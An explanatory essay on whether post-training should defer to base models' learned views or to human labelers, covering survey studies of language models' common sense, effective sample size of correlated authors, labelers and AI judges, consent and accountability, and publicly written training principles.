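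Everyday customs can vary a lot even within one country. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people in each of five Indian regions 611 questions about daily life. They counted a region as having an answer if at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, but they all gave the same answer to only 52 of them (39.4%). For instance, people in the south named the bull-taming sport jallikattu as a harvest festival game, while people in central India named kite flying.

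Five people per region is very few, and the researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Still, there was often no national custom for a model to learn. When they asked eight language models about India without naming a region, the models chose answers from the north and center 30–40% more often than expected. A labeler from eastern India who corrected such an answer might look biased even though she was right about her own region. All eight were finished models rather than base models, so the result doesn't show whether the preference came from pretraining.

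### Language models on the same claims

Nguyen and colleagues put Whiting and Watts's two questions to 35 language models. They first scored each model as if it were a human participant, by how often it agreed with the majority and how often it correctly predicted the majority's answer. The median person scored 79.4% and the average model scored 71.9%. When they compared each model with every participant on the claims that participant had rated, 25 of the 35 models ranked below the median person. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, ranked above 64.5% of people.

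Larger models generally did better, gaining 8.6 points on average for a tenfold increase in size. People had a small advantage because their own answers counted toward the majority, but the findings held under an alternative calculation meant to correct for this.

In a second test, the researchers treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes, and used it to calculate each claim's commonsensicality in that population. The best models' scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human participants.

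The models' shortfall is probably larger than those two numbers suggest. Each half has only about 12 ratings per claim, so chance lowers the 0.60 correlation between halves. The usual statistical correction implies that a perfect model of this population would correlate at about 0.87 with the full set of human scores.

These results don't directly test a base model's common sense, because all 35 models had been through post-training. Many of them gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, which Nguyen and colleagues think probably comes from instruction training and human feedback. Within OpenAI's family, the correlation fell from 0.33 for GPT-3.5 to 0.13 for GPT-4o. Base models might do better on this test.

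Together, the 35 models explained 36% of the variation in human scores, while no single model explained more than 17%. But the researchers had to use the human ratings to set each model's weight, so a developer doing the same would need the kind of survey that deferring to a model was supposed to replace.

### A million authors and forty labelers

Breadth of authorship is the simplest argument for deference. Millions of people wrote the web text, so their individual mistakes should largely cancel out. But mistakes cancel this well only if they are independent, and web authors read the same news and copy one another. Repetition can also influence what people believe when the sources aren't independent, according to research cited in *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*

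Survey statisticians measure this loss with the **effective sample size**, the number of independent people whose average would be as precise as the group's. Suppose $n$ people make errors of typical size $\sigma$, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent people would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

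$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, a million authors count as about 10 independent authors. Adding more would make almost no difference, because the effective sample size cannot exceed $1/\rho$. For labelers, if $\rho = 0.05$, 40 of them count as about 14 independent labelers.

These correlations are illustrative, and the real ones presumably vary by topic. If the authors' correlation were also 0.05, they would count as about 20 voices, more than the labelers.

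The formula also leaves any shared bias untouched. The table shows how far each group's average would typically miss the truth on a 100-point scale, with $\sigma = 20$:

| Group | Effective voices | Typical miss with no shared bias | Typical miss with a shared bias of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 authors, $\rho = 0.1$ | 10 | 6.3 | 11.8 |
| 40 labelers, $\rho = 0.05$ | 14 | 5.4 | 11.4 |

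A difference in bias matters far more here than the difference between 10 voices and 14. If the authors had no shared bias and the labelers had a shared bias of 10 points, the authors would be much more accurate despite counting as fewer voices. The number of voices is therefore not a reason to trust either group over the other until someone has estimated their biases.

The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, made this mistake before the 1936 presidential election. It received about 2.4 million replies to its poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt with 57% of the vote. Roosevelt won with about 61%. The magazine took many of its respondents' names from lists of telephone and car owners, and people who disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply.

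The effective number of authors also falls when some write much more than others. Suppose 1% of a million authors write 1,000 pages each and everyone else writes one. Even if their errors were independent, the million would count as only about 12,000 authors who each wrote the same amount. A correlation of 0.1 between authors' errors would reduce the effective number far more.

Researchers have measured these correlations among AI judges, which increasingly replace human labelers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families counted as only about two independent votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a panel of 32 judges counted as between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes, depending on the task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges counted as 3.51 independent votes, even when all ten agreed.

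Combining judges can still help when their errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations had an average error correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any one of them. The nine-judge panel, however, did not meaningfully beat its best member. These figures don't apply directly to web authors, because AI models learn from similar text and may therefore make more similar errors than the people who wrote it.

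The formula is also limited because it describes a plain average, while a base model can distinguish different kinds of writers. The model can therefore know more physics than ten random writers could teach it. But pretraining rewards it for predicting each kind of writer and doesn't reward it for favoring the more reliable ones.

### Independence from the company's instructions

Web authors also never saw the company's instructions to labelers. If the company tells labelers to reward a cautious tone, all of them may learn to reward it too much. Comparing labelers with one another won't reveal this problem, but comparing them with a base model might. This seems the strongest argument for consulting the base model, since it depends on web authors and labelers having different biases, not on the number of authors.

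However, the base model isn't fully independent of the company, which selects its training text, and different developers' base models can favor different values. A company that wanted to give its model a particular slant could do so when selecting that text or when instructing labelers. The labelers' instructions are at least a document that someone could publish and criticize.

The base model's independence from the instructions also doesn't help when the instructions are right, for example because they mention a new law that most web pages predate.

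### Knowing a concept and having the final say

Another argument is that a base model must learn concepts like honesty and harm in pretraining, because a few thousand labeled comparisons could hardly teach them. On this view, the labels work because the model only needs to learn which of its concepts the labelers care about. The success of some label-free methods supports this view. Its defenders conclude that post-training should change the base model as little as possible.

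This is a good reason to use the base model to interpret a rule, but not to overrule one. A model that has learned the concept of racism can use it either to avoid racist answers or to write them. If labelers reward honesty in a few hundred examples, it makes sense to use the base model's concept of honesty to extend that preference to new cases. But if they consistently reject the model's default answer, its understanding of the question doesn't show that the answer was better.

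The two survey questions help separate these roles. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the claim "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree with it. On average, models' answers to the two questions differed about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. A developer can therefore use a model's predictions of public opinion without giving that opinion any authority over the model's answers.

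### Frequency and endorsement

A base model learns what people write, which differs from what they believe. People seldom write down what everyone knows, such as that a grain of sand is very small. They often repeat things that are funny, alarming or well phrased. The line about showing up, for example, is famous, but only 12 of the 21 people who rated it agreed with it.

Liu reports that among Whiting and Watts's claims, the ones people offered when asked directly for common sense scored higher than the ones from sources such as campaign emails, where writers appeal to common sense to win an argument. The web contains a lot of this second kind of writing.

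People find plain, literal statements more commonsensical than figures of speech, but in the population simulated by Gemini Pro 1.0, figures of speech scored 3.67 points higher. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned this from training text that contained too many figures of speech. This is only a guess, and with several other models literal statements scored higher, as they did with people.

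A base model learns from the words around a claim, so it can often distinguish a denial from an endorsement. A simple count of mentions would instead make a myth look popular even when the pages mentioning it were debunking it. The model has more trouble when people sincerely misjudge what others believe. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* reports that people in Whiting and Watts's survey systematically overestimated how many others shared religious beliefs. A model trained on people's accounts of what "everyone" believes could make the same mistake.

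### Consent and accountability

Even a perfect record of what web authors believed wouldn't necessarily have authority over labelers. Web authors differ from voters, who know what they are deciding and can change their minds at the next election. Someone who described a divorce on a forum in 2012 wasn't deciding how a chatbot should advise strangers, and most such writers never agreed to have their words used this way.

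The lack of consent matters less if developers treat the text only as evidence, though the people who wrote it may have other objections, such as copyright or payment. Dictionary editors don't ask permission to study how people use words, and their readers don't mistake the result for a vote. But anyone who argues that labelers should give way because humanity has already spoken is treating the text as a decision that nobody actually made.

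Labelers have no democratic mandate either. They agreed to do the work, but a company chose them and wrote their instructions. Their main advantage is that a developer can check and change what they do, for example by showing a labeler the same comparison twice, asking for reasons, or replacing someone whose judgments are careless. Collecting new labels would also usually cost far less than pretraining a large model again on different text.

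Developers can also recruit labelers to represent a population. With a random sample of 1,000 people, they can estimate the share of the population that holds an opinion to within about 3 percentage points, however large the population is. They can't calculate a similar margin of error for web text, because nobody knows each person's chance of appearing in it. Random samples are hard to get, though, and hiring whoever is available online won't produce one.

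Companies rarely give outsiders the preference data they would need to check the labelers, whereas the training text for Olmo 3 is public. An outside researcher may therefore find it easier to examine an open base model's sources than a commercial model's labelers. The labelers' greater accountability matters only if the company checks their work, and the public can benefit from it only if the company publishes what it finds.

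### Wider pools, public principles and reported disagreement

Developers can also correct biased labelers by widening the pool, which helps most if the new labelers make different mistakes from the old ones. If the correlation between labelers' errors is 0.05, going from 40 labelers to 400 raises the effective number of independent labelers only from 14 to 19. Keeping 40 labelers but lowering the correlation to 0.01 raises it to 29.

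Evidence from AI judges supports the same conclusion. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt for the same family. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors.

The clearest result on human feedback comes from the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, in which feedback from the whole public removed most of the disagreement between two copies of a model. This doesn't prove that the copies' answers became more accurate. Developers also need to recruit labelers who differ in ways that matter to the task. A national quota in India could still leave out people from the east, and balancing labelers by political party wouldn't guarantee that any of them spoke African American English.

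Developers can also ask the public to help write the principles that guide training. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in 2023 with about 1,000 American adults, who proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a list of principles, then trained one model on that list and another on a list written by its own staff.

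The two lists overlapped by roughly half. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias than the other model on a test covering nine social categories, and the two did about equally well on language and mathematics. Their answers also reflected similar political views, so changing the principles may not remove a political lean that a model learned elsewhere.

Unlike web authors, these participants knew what they were being asked to decide. But Anthropic chose the participants' country, edited their statements and ran the training. The process also left out statements that divided the participants, such as those about whether the common good should come before individual liberty, so it didn't settle the disputes in which labelers' leanings are likely to matter most.

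For those disputes, a developer could have the model report the disagreement instead of taking a side. The model might say roughly what share of people agree with an aphorism. Those figures should come from people, because even the best model in the common-sense survey was a poor guide to how far people agreed. A panel of AI judges is only slightly more useful here. The 32 judges in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* had an effective size of 2.3 to 3.75 for errors in estimating the spread of answers, compared with about 2 for right-or-wrong errors.

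Measuring how much people disagree takes many more labelers than finding a majority. When 12 of 21 people agree with a claim, the estimate of 57% has a margin of error of about 21 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take nearly 400 people.

The training method also has to preserve the disagreement. RLHF with a weak KL penalty can erase it, as it did in Dierking and colleagues' runs, while SFT on a mixture of answers may preserve more.

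Reporting labelers' disagreement works better for questions of opinion than for questions of fact, where a user needs the evidence more than a poll result. It also can't settle what a model should do. If someone asks how to override a nuclear reactor's controls, the model has to either provide the steps or refuse, even when labelers disagree.
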